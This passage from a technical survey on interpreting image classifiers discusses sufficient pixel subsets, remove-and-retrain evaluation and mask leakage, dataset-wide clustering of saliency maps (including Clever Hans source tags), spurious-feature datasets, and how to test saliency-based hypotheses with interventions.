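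Four people tried to classify 100 such images, all of which the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. They were right 19.2% of the time with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%. People classify full CIFAR-10 images with about 94% accuracy, according to an earlier estimate. Carter and colleagues suggest that people beat chance by using colour, since blue pixels make a ship, an aeroplane or a bird more likely. The sample was small, and the participants had no practice with masked images. However, the networks had no practice with them either, and the gap is too large for either limitation to explain.

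However, other networks also classify these subsets poorly. One ResNet18 correctly classified 94.8% of the images when they were masked to show only the pixels it had chosen. On the same masked images, a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, scored 25.8%, a ResNet20 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%. The comparison with people is rough, because these figures cover the whole test set and people saw only 100 images, but the other networks' accuracy was much closer to people's than to that of the network that chose the pixels. The subsets are therefore mostly evidence for one particular set of weights, not for convolutional networks in general.

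Overconfidence explains only some of this. Temperature scaling divides a network's logits by a constant so that its probabilities match its accuracy more closely. After this correction, the average subset grew from 2.4% to 2.9% of the image for ResNet20 and from 2.5% to 3.5% for ResNet18. It reached 8.3% for VGG16, but only 23 test images still had a probability of 0.99, down from 9,048.

Misclassified images also had smaller subsets on average than correctly classified ones. This held at every threshold, both on the ordinary test set and on CIFAR-10-C, a version with noise, blur and other corruptions. The result is surprising because the networks are less confident when they are wrong, which leaves less room to remove pixels. Carter and colleagues think it suggests that reliance on small, meaningless subsets may be causing errors. Another possibility is that a misclassified image contains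 a few misleading pixels and many that support the true class. Removing the supporting pixels would quickly raise the probability of the wrong class, so a small subset would be enough. Comparing subset sizes can't distinguish these explanations.

### Skies and table tops in ImageNet

For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues used the faster, gradient-based search on a pretrained Inception v3 network. On average, 9.14% of an image, or about 8,200 pixels, was enough for a probability of 0.9. Class averages ranged from 1.1% for "bearskin", the tall fur hat, to 40.0% for "English foxhound". In a photograph of a pizza, the subset followed the edge of the plate and the table. The subset for a giant panda included bamboo, and the one for a traffic light lay in the sky.

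ResNet50 lost more accuracy than Inception v3 when limited to a small subset of pixels. Inception v3 classified 73.87% of images correctly from the 10% of pixels the search selected in each image, compared with 77.21% from full images. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 76.13% on full images to 45.14% with 10% of the pixels and 68.35% with 20%. ResNet50 may need more pixels, or the approximate search may work less well on it.

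Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the subsets for Inception v3 clustered along the borders. Carter and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds, since the labelled object is usually near the centre. Their checks on CIFAR-10 weaken this conclusion. ResNet20's subsets clustered along the bottom edge, but only because of how the algorithm broke ties between equally unimportant pixels. When the researchers broke ties at random, the cluster moved towards the centre. For ResNet18, switching from the exhaustive search to the gradient-based one moved the pixels towards the edges. All of these subsets are sufficient, but their location depends partly on the search. Since the ImageNet subsets came from the gradient-based search, their border pattern is a reason to test the network on changed backgrounds, but it doesn't measure how much the network uses backgrounds.

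### Training new networks on the subsets

A network might be confident about 51 pixels because it behaves strangely on unusual inputs. To rule this out, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the 5% subsets of the training images and tested them on the 5% subsets of the test images. A new ResNet20 reached 92.49% accuracy, compared with 92.52% for full images and 50.25% for random 5% subsets. Networks of a different type from the one that chose the pixels also did well. The researchers infer that the subsets contain real statistical signals that hold across CIFAR-10 and don't depend on any one model.

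The masked test images can carry information that was not in the original photographs, which weakens the inference. For each test image, a trained network selected which pixels to keep based on how they supported its own prediction. The researchers used the predicted class instead of the true label, which prevents the label from leaking directly. But the prediction is correct more than 92% of the time, so a new network that can infer the prediction from which pixels were kept will score about as well as the original network.

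### Removing pixels and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) had introduced a similar procedure, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), to compare saliency methods. ROAR ranks the pixels of every training and test image by importance in the saliency map and replaces the top share with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The more accuracy falls, the better the saliency method is supposed to have identified the important pixels.

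The retraining is done because masked images look unlike anything in the original training set. With 90% of ImageNet pixels removed at random, an ordinary ResNet-50 was right 0.5% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on images masked the same way reached 63.53%, compared with 76.68% on intact images. Most of the original drop therefore came from the images' unfamiliar appearance rather than missing information.

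Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial task with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the 12 useless inputs as most important. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless inputs, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they started removing the four informative inputs. In ROAR tests on real photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking.

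The overinterpretation experiment reverses ROAR by keeping the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, and high accuracy counts as success. In both experiments, the new network's input shows which pixels are missing as well as the colours of those that remain.

### Information in the shape of the mask

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate these two sources of information. Let $C$ be the true class, $M$ the mask, and $x'$ the image after the removed pixels have a new fill. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the number of bits that knowing $A$ reveals about $B$, on average. Then

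$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. On the right, the first term is the information the image gives about the class when the mask is already known, and the second is the information the mask gives by itself. The last term is the information the mask would add when the filled image is already known. If the fill makes the holes easy to see, the last term is zero, and the retrained network can use all the information the mask gives about the class.

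Suppose ships and lorries are equally common, the pixels in every image are random noise, and a selection method keeps the left half of each ship image and the right half of each lorry image. With a plain grey fill, the three terms on the right are 0, 1 and 0, so the total is one bit. A new network can classify every image correctly by checking which half is grey. If the fill hid the holes completely, the terms would be 0, 1 and 1, and the network could only guess.

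Rong and colleagues tested how much real masks reveal by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without pixel colours. It reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from a smoothed version of integrated gradients, compared with 85% for full images. They also found that a small network could distinguish filled pixels from original ones almost without error when the fill was a constant colour. Carter and colleagues also used a constant colour, so their new networks could detect the masks.

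These masks came from gradient methods and not from backward selection, so the 80% doesn't measure the leakage in the overinterpretation study. The direct test would be to train a network on the positions of the 51 pixels and nothing else, which Carter and colleagues did not report. Their supplement does contain indirect evidence, in the accuracy of networks trained and tested on subsets that a different type of network had chosen:

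| Network that chose the pixels | Its own accuracy on them | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.48% | 92.49% | 92.53% | 92.47% |
| ResNet18 | 94.76% | 94.88% | 94.96% | 94.88% |
| VGG16 | 93.27% | 92.05% | 92.57% | 92.60% |

Accuracy depends much more on which network chose the pixels than on which network learned from them. A ResNet20 trained on full images gets 92.52%, but one trained on only 5% of the pixels gets 94.88% if a ResNet18 selected them. Deleting pixels can't add information about the class, so the improvement must come from the selection. A ResNet18 drops from 95.17% when trained on full images to 92.53% when trained on pixels that a ResNet20 selected. Both results are what one would expect if networks trained on selected pixels mainly learn to recover the selecting network's predictions, including the wrong ones.

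Leakage would also explain why existing networks classify the subsets so poorly but new ones learn them so easily. Existing networks were never trained to associate a pattern of holes with a class, whereas a new network is trained on 50,000 examples of that association.

Tests on full images support the same conclusion, though less clearly. When training included random crops and flips, networks trained on selected subsets scored 11% to 14% on full images, barely above chance, compared with 21% to 37% for networks trained on random subsets. Carter and colleagues caution that full images are unfamiliar to any network trained on masked ones, but this applies to both groups. Without the crops and flips, the results were mixed, and VGG16 did better after training on selected subsets.

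On ImageNet, the choice of pixels matters less. A new Inception v3 reached 71.37% accuracy on selected 10% subsets and 64.53% on random ones. Random subsets did better on top-five accuracy, at 85.36% against 83.73%. Random positions can't leak a prediction, so the random-subset results, like the 63.53% in the ROAR study, are good evidence that a scattered tenth of a photograph's pixels retains much of its information. They are not evidence that people cannot read such subsets, because the human test used only selected subsets from CIFAR-10.

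### A fill that hides the holes

Rong and colleagues reduce leakage by making filled pixels hard to recognise. They replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving each direct neighbour a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal neighbour 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the averages form a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. They then add a little random noise to prevent a network from detecting the exact averages.

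Rong and colleagues compared eight saliency methods by removing either the most important or the least important pixels first. A good method should do well in both tests. With a constant fill and retraining, the two rankings of the methods were almost uncorrelated ($-0.01$). With the new fill, the correlation was 0.61. The results with and without retraining also became similar, with their correlations for the two orders of removal rising from 0.15 and 0.09 to 0.84 and 0.94. They therefore dropped the retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one saliency method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds, and called the result ROAD, for "remove and debias".

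Repeating the overinterpretation experiment with this fill would be a fairer test but would not stop every leak. If the search keeps mostly blue pixels whenever the first network predicts "ship", the colours reveal the prediction. In the formula, this is information in the image, not in the mask, so no fill can remove it. A stricter test would choose the pixels without using any prediction for the test image, for example by keeping the same pixel positions in every image.

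Tests that remove pixels have a more general problem. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) point out that retraining produces a different model from the one the saliency map describes, but without retraining, the model is tested on images unlike its training data. ROAD reduces the second problem but doesn't eliminate it.

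ROAD scores also depend on the geometry of the mask. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred saliency maps with a Gaussian filter or replaced each value with the largest one nearby. Neither operation uses the model or the image, so neither can add information about what the model depends on. But blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Taking the largest nearby value improved ROAR in 74 and ROAD in 76. These counts include small differences, and Grad-CAM maps, which are already coarse, showed no consistent benefit under ROAR. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* reported what may be the same effect in 2021. Smoothing the maps from a method called InputIBA brought its ROAR result on CIFAR-10 level with those of Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations.

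The likely reason is that a compact hole destroys more information than scattered holes of the same area, because a missing pixel usually resembles its neighbours. Song and colleagues removed half of each image in CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, and retrained a network. It reached 70.99% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28.15% when they formed a single rectangle. They treat this effect as separate from leakage through the mask. Both problems affect the overinterpretation study, where scattered pixels help a new network do well. The study's random subsets control for the scattering but not the leakage.

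### From acceptance to reliance

Leakage can't explain why the original networks accept unreadable subsets, because those networks were never trained on masked images. The finding does depend on how the removed pixels are filled in, as does any claim that a subset is sufficient. It also doesn't establish that a network relies on these pixels when given the whole photograph. In one photograph of a traffic light, the subset lay in the sky, which Carter and colleagues warn is a concern for self-driving cars. The subset shows that some sky pixels on a plain background are enough for the output "traffic light". Testing whether the network would miss a traffic light in front of a building would require replacing the sky with a building.

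The claim about the benchmarks is much weaker. CIFAR-10 may well contain patterns that predict the label and mean nothing to people, but the retrained networks' accuracy of 92% or more doesn't show this, because the first network's predictions could account for nearly all of it. Carter and colleagues trace overinterpretation to the training data and call for careful curation, although they also found that ensembles and random removal of input pixels gave larger subsets. If the subsets mostly reflect the weights of individual networks, as their poor transfer suggests, cleaning the data may not help much.

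Carter and colleagues also ran the gradient-based search on a vision transformer with 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet. They found subsets that looked just as meaningless, but they gave only examples and did not report average sizes, accuracy on the subsets or a human test. The SEAMS experiments on a small transformer don't show how much transformers overinterpret either, because their interpolated fill restores much of the missing image. To measure overinterpretation in a newer network, researchers would need to search for scattered subsets with a fixed fill and show the same masked images to people.

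## Finding patterns across a whole dataset of saliency maps

A saliency map describes a model's response to one image, so a few maps are weak evidence about how the model treats a whole class. Suppose a classifier relies on a watermark that appears in a fifth of its ship photographs. A random sample of ten maps has an 11% chance of including no watermarked photographs ($0.8^{10}$). If only 2% of the photographs carry the watermark, that chance is 82% for ten maps and still 13% for a hundred. This calculation doesn't apply to hand-picked maps, because people tend to choose the ones that look clear or strange.

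A map can also fail to show the dependence. In the toy classifier, the water got zero importance because the hull signal was slightly stronger. The water would show up only in the maps of photographs where the hull is less visible.

The simplest way to combine maps is to average them pixel by pixel, but this loses most of the detail. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, show that a network recognises some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. The average of its ship maps, however, only highlights the centre of the image. More useful summaries group similar maps or compare them with labelled regions, and some recent methods replace the maps with named concepts. All of these approaches produce hypotheses that researchers still have to confirm by changing images.

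### Clustering the maps of one class

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to find the different ways in which a classifier recognises one class. It has four steps.

1. Compute a map for every image of the class, using layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink the maps to one small, common size, which makes them faster to compare and leaves fewer numbers for the statistics to handle.
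3. Group the maps by spectral clustering, so that maps with importance in similar places end up together.
4. Use the eigenvalues from the clustering to judge whether the groups are well separated, and inspect the few that stand out.

Spectral clustering links every pair of maps $i$ and $j$ with a weight $w_{ij}$, which is large if the maps are alike. Its basic form computes the eigenvalues of $L=D-W$, where $W$ contains the weights and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of their row sums. If the maps formed $k$ groups with no links between them, exactly $k$ eigenvalues would be zero. Suppose two ship maps highlight the centre and two highlight a corner, with a weight of 1 within each pair and 0.05 between pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.2, 2.1 and 2.1, and the jump after the second one indicates two groups.

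Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs covering 20 object classes. They compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that feeds statistics about local edge patterns into a linear classifier. They scored both by average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images of a class above the rest. The two were almost equal on horses (81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier), although the network was well ahead on average across all classes (72.12% against 59.99%). The older model also matched the network on chairs and sofas, so its result on horses was not unusual enough for the scores alone to have revealed a fault.

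In some photographs, the network's saliency map covered the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map centred on a source tag in the lower left corner, a small piece of text marking the photograph's origin. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. Cutting it out greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but barely affected the network's. Adding a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". Lapuschkin and colleagues call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

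The researchers had already noticed the tag in individual maps before SpRAy found it. SpRAy separated the horse maps into four groups: a horse and rider, a tag in an upright photograph, a tag in a wide photograph, and hurdles or other signs of riding. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* describes tools for recreating this analysis and browsing the clusters.

A fault in the neural network is better evidence that clustering can discover something new. The network accepted only square images, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded the photographs by repeating their border pixels. Around aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it to recognise the class. They had missed this when they looked through maps for all 20 classes, and found it only after the eigenvalues for "aeroplane" showed clearly separated groups. Changing the padding then strongly affected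 the network's output.

The same study contains a real case of the ship problem. The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats mainly by water at the bottom of the image. It classified a photograph of a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane", with strong evidence against "boat". For the neural network, the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for a boat. The shipwreck test used only one photograph, but the Fisher vector classifier relied on water in almost all the boat images.

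SpRAy compares maps position by position, so it can split one spurious feature into several clusters. Hinns and Martens (2025) raise this objection in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*. The horse result supports it, because the tag formed separate groups in upright and wide photographs. A watermark that moved around freely might not form a visible cluster. A person also has to work out what the maps in a cluster have in common and whether that feature belongs to the class.

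### Sorting a network's features into core and spurious

Human judgement can cover more images if people label a network's internal features rather than individual saliency maps. Singla and Feizi (2021) used this approach in *Salient ImageNet* to find spurious features in ImageNet. They call a visual feature "core" if it is always part of the object, whereas fingers, for example, are a spurious feature for the class "band aid".

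Their features are the 2,048 units in the layer just before the logits of a ResNet-50. This network had adversarial training, which means that it learned from images altered to mislead it. Units in such networks often respond to things that people can recognise. For each class $c$, Singla and Feizi rank the units by

$$\text{IV}_{c,j}=\bar r_j(c)\,w_{c,j}$$

where $\bar r_j(c)$ is the average activation of unit $j$ over the training images that the network assigns to the class, and $w_{c,j}$ is the unit's weight in the class's logit. A unit with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 therefore adds 1 to the logit on average. An earlier method had selected units associated with the model's errors, but this can miss a spurious feature that usually leads to the right answer, as water does for ships.

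Singla and Feizi showed crowd workers the five images that activated each unit most, with a heat map for each. They also showed versions of the images that an optimiser had altered to increase the unit's activation. The altered images helped when a heat map was ambiguous. One heat map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image made clear that the unit responded to the wires. Five workers judged whether each feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority decided.

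The study covered 232 classes and the five highest-ranked features for each. Of these 1,160 features, the workers judged 160 to be spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. These figures can't be extended to all of ImageNet, because Singla and Feizi chose classes on which several models had very high or very low accuracy.

They then applied each label to the 65 training images of the class that activated the unit most. A second study with crowd workers found this step to be 95% accurate. This produced a dataset of 52,521 images with masks for core and spurious regions, which researchers can use to test any classifier by adding noise to one region at a time. For the class "drake", noise on any of the spurious features reduced a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any of the core features reduced it by less than 5%. Overall, the effect on accuracy in four standard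 networks did not differ significantly between noise on core regions and noise on spurious regions. However, the test images are those in which a feature is most prominent, so the results probably overstate its importance for an average image of the class.

Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss signals that have no location in the image, such as a person's gender or race. They also examine only five units per class, all from one adversarially trained network. A different classifier might rely on features that none of these units represent, including scattered pixels like those in the overinterpretation study.

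### Comparing maps with the outlines of objects

If a dataset includes the outline of each object, a computer can check whether a saliency map highlights the object or the background. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) introduced such a dataset, RIVAL10, built from about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes. It has masks for the whole object and for 18 attributes, such as wheels and floppy ears.

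They first measured each model's dependence on objects and backgrounds without saliency maps. They added random noise either to the object (the foreground) or to the background and recorded the accuracy in each case, $a_{\text{fg}}$ and $a_{\text{bg}}$. If $\bar a$ is the average of the two, the relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\text{RFS}=\frac{a_{\text{bg}}-a_{\text{fg}}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

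The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average accuracy, so the measure runs from $-1$ to 1 and can be used to compare models that tolerate noise to different degrees. A model with 80% accuracy under background noise and 60% under object noise has a gap of 0.2 out of a possible 0.6, which gives 0.33. A negative value means that background noise reduces accuracy more than object noise does.

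All the models were about 90% accurate or better on clean images, but their sensitivities differed widely. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest sensitivities, well below those of ordinary ResNets. Contrastive training, in which a network learns which images or captions belong together instead of learning class labels, also tended to lower sensitivity. In vision transformers, sensitivity to the object rose as the noise increased, while in ResNets it stayed about the same. For images of ships, the models were often more sensitive to noise in the background than to noise on the ship.

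Moayeri and colleagues then computed Grad-CAM maps and sorted the photographs by average importance on the object minus average importance in the background. The images at the bottom of the list, where the background was most important relative to the object, made it easy to see what the models might be using. The maps highlighted water and coasts for ships, and twigs, branches and bird feeders for birds. Someone with a thousand ship photographs can therefore start by checking the twenty at the bottom of the list.

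The maps were much less useful for comparing models. Moayeri and colleagues turned each map into a mask by keeping values above 0.5, then measured the mask's overlap with the object. The average overlap was similar across models, even though the noise test had shown large differences between them. A thresholded map shows where importance is concentrated, but not how far corrupting the background would lower the output, so two models can have the same map and differ greatly in how much background noise they tolerate.

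In the noise test, a model may lose accuracy even if it doesn't rely on what the backgrounds contain. Moayeri and colleagues also replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Adversarially trained ResNets and networks trained with the contrastive method SimCLR lost the most accuracy, which is consistent with the noise results.

This finding also affects how to interpret *Salient ImageNet*, which takes its features from an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Such a network may have more background features than an ordinary one, so other models may not rely on the spurious features found in it. Singla and Feizi's noise tests on standard networks are therefore essential to their evidence.

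### Averaging importance over named segments

Hinns and Martens group importance by what a region shows instead of where it lies. Their segment attribution tables take saliency maps from any method, together with a segmentation of each image into named parts such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark". For a segment with mask $M_i$, which is 1 inside the segment and 0 elsewhere, the table records the average importance of its $Z_i$ pixels:

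$$\bar a_i=\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{x,y}(M_i)_{x,y}\,A_{x,y}$$

Here $A$ is the saliency map. The method takes the absolute value after averaging, so positive and negative importance within a segment cancel out. A segment that is half strong evidence for the class and half strong evidence against it can therefore look unimportant.

There are two ways to combine the tables for individual images. Relative aggregation averages a segment's importance over only the images that contain it, while absolute aggregation averages over all images and counts the importance as zero where the segment is absent. Suppose a watermark appears in 10 of 100 images, with an average importance of 0.05 in those 10, and eyes appear in all 100 with an average of 0.01. Relative aggregation ranks the watermark first (0.05 against 0.01), while absolute aggregation ranks the eyes first (0.01 against 0.005). Relative aggregation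 is better for finding a rare spurious feature, but a segment that appears in only two or three images can reach the top by chance.

To test the tables, Hinns and Martens trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras and put watermarks in random corners of some zebra photographs. They varied the share of marked zebras in the training set and computed maps on a test set in which every zebra had a watermark. The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once about 15% of the training zebras were marked. Accuracy differed little between marked and unmarked test images until the share passed 25%. At the highest shares, the networks used only the watermark and classified every unmarked zebra as a horse.

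The experiment shows that the tables can reveal a dependence before it noticeably affects accuracy, and that the position of the watermark doesn't matter. It is a weaker test of whether the method can find a dependence that nobody suspected, because the researchers themselves put "watermark" on the list of twelve parts they gave the segmentation model to find. If they had left it out, no row of the table would have shown it.

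They also applied the method to a dataset of human actions in which each action has a typical setting, such as a rock wall for climbing. They compared a network trained on these typical images with one whose training set also included other settings. For climbing, diving and fishing, the person was more important to the second network than to the first. But the person was the most important segment in only one of the six combinations of network and action, so both networks still seemed to depend heavily on the setting.

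Hinns and Martens acknowledge that wrong labels, undetected objects and segments of the wrong size can make the method less useful. If the segmentation marks a ship as a single object, the table can't show whether the anchor or the funnel mattered. Any errors in the saliency maps also carry over into the tables.

### Minimal sets of concepts

A ranking of segments doesn't show which segments would be enough for the classification, or which the model needs in combination. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for sufficient and necessary sets of concepts instead of pixels. They call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation and a minimal necessary set a contrastive explanation.

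The method needs access to the classifier's internal representation, a vocabulary of 150 to 300 concepts, and CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. It does not use saliency maps. It translates the classifier's representation of an image into CLIP's space, erases some concepts there, and translates the result back. The last part of the classifier then makes a new prediction. The user chooses a set of images to explain, such as all correctly classified ships, and the method counts how many of them each minimal set of concepts explains.

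One way to erase concepts is to change the representation $z$ to

$$r=z-CG^{+}(C^{\top}z-t)$$

The columns of $C$ are the concept vectors, $G=C^{\top}C$, and $G^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse. The vector $t$ gives each concept's target score, which is zero for concepts to be erased and the original score for the rest. Suppose "harbour" is $(1,0)$, "sea" is $(0.6,0.8)$ and the image is $(3,2)$. Erasing the sea while keeping the harbour score at 3 gives $(3,-2.25)$. Because the two concepts overlap, the second coordinate has to fall from 2 to $-2.25$, perhaps a value that no real photograph would produce, which is also a problem with masked images.

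Checking that a set of concepts is sufficient would require testing every combination of the other concepts. Canizales and colleagues reduce this to a single test by assuming that restoring a concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. They give some evidence for this assumption, but the corresponding assumption about pixels and class scores failed for the porcupine photograph, where showing less of the image raised the logit.

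They tested a CLIP classifier and two types of convolutional network, ResNet18 and VGG19, on RIVAL10 and on satellite images. For some correctly classified ship photographs, "harbour" alone was a sufficient concept, much like water in the ship example. In most of the cases they studied, ten or fewer explanations accounted for every image, and sets of one or two concepts covered more images than larger sets. A single image often has hundreds of explanations, so a few are likely to be shared, which makes this coverage less impressive. The figures also exclude images whose prediction changed during the procedure even when no concept was to be erased.

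Some of the most common explanations are hard to believe. For satellite images of annual crops, "fairy" and "coal" were each sufficient, and one set for ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". The model may really respond to something odd, or the vector for "fairy" may happen to match a pattern of fields that has no name in the vocabulary. VGG19 had the most implausible explanations, and Canizales and colleagues suggest that poor translation to and from CLIP's space may be the reason. If a model relies on a feature that the vocabulary has no word for, that feature will appear under another name or not at all.

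### Describing a class from output probabilities alone

Many commercial classifiers give users only the output probabilities, so users cannot see the gradients, internal features or, often, the training data. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) searches for words that describe what such a classifier associates with a class. It starts with a prompt such as "a picture of a random object", turns it into an image with a text-to-image model, and records the probability that the classifier gives to the chosen class. One language model then suggests changes to the prompt and another makes them, depending on whether the probability is rising and how far it is from a target. *UNBOX* also turns single words from successful prompts into images, and returns the five words whose images get the highest probabilities.

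Carnemolla and colleagues compared these words with the class names for 30 ImageNet classes, using a similarity score on which random words get 0.03. For a ResNet50, UNBOX scored 0.64, while CLIPDissect, a method with access to the network's weights and to images, scored 0.77. For a vision transformer, UNBOX scored 0.49 and CLIPDissect scored 0.27.

This score is a poor measure of how well a method finds spurious features. If a classifier recognises snorkels by water, "water" correctly describes what it learned but lowers the similarity to "snorkel". Carnemolla and colleagues make this point, and their ResNet50 did respond to water, waves and marine animals as signs of a snorkel. A low score can therefore mean that the method failed or that it found a real fault in the classifier.

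They also tested UNBOX on Waterbirds, a dataset that deliberately pairs types of bird with backgrounds. They started from "a picture of a bird" and used another model to describe the generated images that scored highly. The most common descriptions included "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds, which matches the known bias. Retraining with groups based on these descriptions raised accuracy on the worst-performing group to 88.6%, from 62.6% with ordinary training.

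The image generator can skew the search because it has its own associations. Given only the word "water", it might add a swimmer with a snorkel, and the classifier's high probability would then be weak evidence of how it responds to water. Checking the generated images would catch obvious cases. The search is also slow. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end graphics processors, so a class that uses all 1,000 steps takes just over four hours.

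UNBOX works least well when a classifier relies on something hard to describe. It failed on "howler monkey", a class whose photographs often show dense foliage with subtle textures, because changes to the prompt had little clear effect on the probability. A saliency map could mark the foliage in a particular photograph, even if nobody could name the pattern the classifier had learned.

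## Turning an observation into a hypothesis that can fail

Browsing saliency maps, or clusters of them, soon leads to guesses about a model. *What do You Mean?* (Balayn, Soilis and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of question behind such browsing. Exploration questions are about which things in the image the model relies on. Validation questions are about candidates chosen in advance, such as whether a classifier recognises ambulances by the cross and the flashing light or by the blue sky behind them. Maps are good for suggesting answers to exploration questions, but answering a validation question requires a test that could contradict the suggestion.

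### Eyes and feet in 3,558 photographs

Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their deletion masks seemed to highlight animals' faces more strongly than their feet. To test this, they used ImageNet photographs in which annotators had marked the visible eyes and feet. They kept the classes with at least ten photographs showing both, which left 3,558 photographs of 76 kinds of vertebrate. They averaged each mask over a 5 by 5 window around every marked point.

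In a deletion mask, low values indicate importance. The average mask value was lower at the eyes than at the feet in all 76 classes. The ratio of the feet average to the eyes average was 3.82 for tigers but only 1.07 for bison. In *Supplementary Materials for "Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation"*, Fong and Vedaldi also give the average ratio for groups of animals, from 4.03 for small mammals to 1.96 for amphibians and reptiles.

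This hypothesis could have failed, and chance can't explain why it didn't. If eyes and feet were equally likely to come out ahead in each class, independently of the other classes, eyes would come out ahead in all 76 about once in $10^{23}$ attempts. A bias in the method is a more plausible worry. Each mask search starts from a disc in the centre of the image, and feet are often near the bottom edge, so this starting point may explain part of the difference. Comparing the eyes with other points at the same distance from the centre would help settle this. The masks are also too coarse to separate an eye from the rest of the face.

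A more basic limit is that the test covers thousands of images but uses only their saliency maps. Nobody hid the eyes or feet to see how the network would respond. The ratio of 3.82 compares mask values, and it doesn't mean that hiding a tiger's eyes would lower the class score 3.82 times as much as hiding its feet. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this kind of gap between the quantity measured and the quantity claimed as one of four ways interpretability findings go wrong. Blurring equal areas around the eyes and feet of the same animals would close the gap.

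### Direct edits to single photographs

Elsewhere, Fong and Vedaldi did edit images directly, but only individual photographs. One was the edit showing that the spoon mattered more than the jar for "chocolate sauce". In a photograph of a truck, a competing method called contrastive excitation backprop had highlighted the rear bumper. Blurring a box around the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850, whereas blurring a box based on Fong and Vedaldi's own mask lowered it substantially.

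The truck result contradicts the natural reading of the competing map, that the bumper helped the network recognise the truck. But the map and the edit may concern different scores. According to the supplement, Fong and Vedaldi computed the competing maps from the logits but judged the edit by the softmax probability. If hiding the bumper lowered a rival class's logit even more than the truck's, the truck's probability would rise even though the map correctly described its logit. Reporting both scores before and after the edit would have shown whether this happened.

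The edits and the animal test have opposite weaknesses. Each edit is an intervention, but it was made on only one photograph, which the researchers chose because its saliency map looked interesting. To test the spoon hypothesis convincingly, researchers must repeat the edit on many photographs chosen without looking at their maps.

### Claims about game-playing agents

Researchers often skip this step. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed how people had used saliency maps to explain deep reinforcement learning agents, which are neural networks that learn by trial and error to choose actions. Most of the agents played Atari video games. The survey found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers. All 46 treated the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation for its behaviour. Only three came with further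 evidence. For one, the evidence was more saliency maps from additional runs of the game. For the other two, researchers changed something in the image to see how the agent responded.

Some of the claims could not have been proved wrong. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to say what observation would show that the agent had understood the diver correctly. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating every such claim in the same form: a set of concepts is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. Each part then has to be specific enough to check.

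They tested three claims of their own in this form, using versions of the games in which they could set the position of every object. Because they edited the state of the game instead of the pixels, the agent still saw a picture the game could produce.

The first claim came from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. A gap through the wall, called a tunnel, lets the ball reach the bricks at the top. The saliency map was bright around a tunnel, which seemed to support a popular idea that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If they do, the bright area should move with the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall sideways, saliency on the tunnel weakened if the wall moved one way and strengthened if it moved the other. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern. The brightness evidently depended on the tunnel's position as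 well as its presence.

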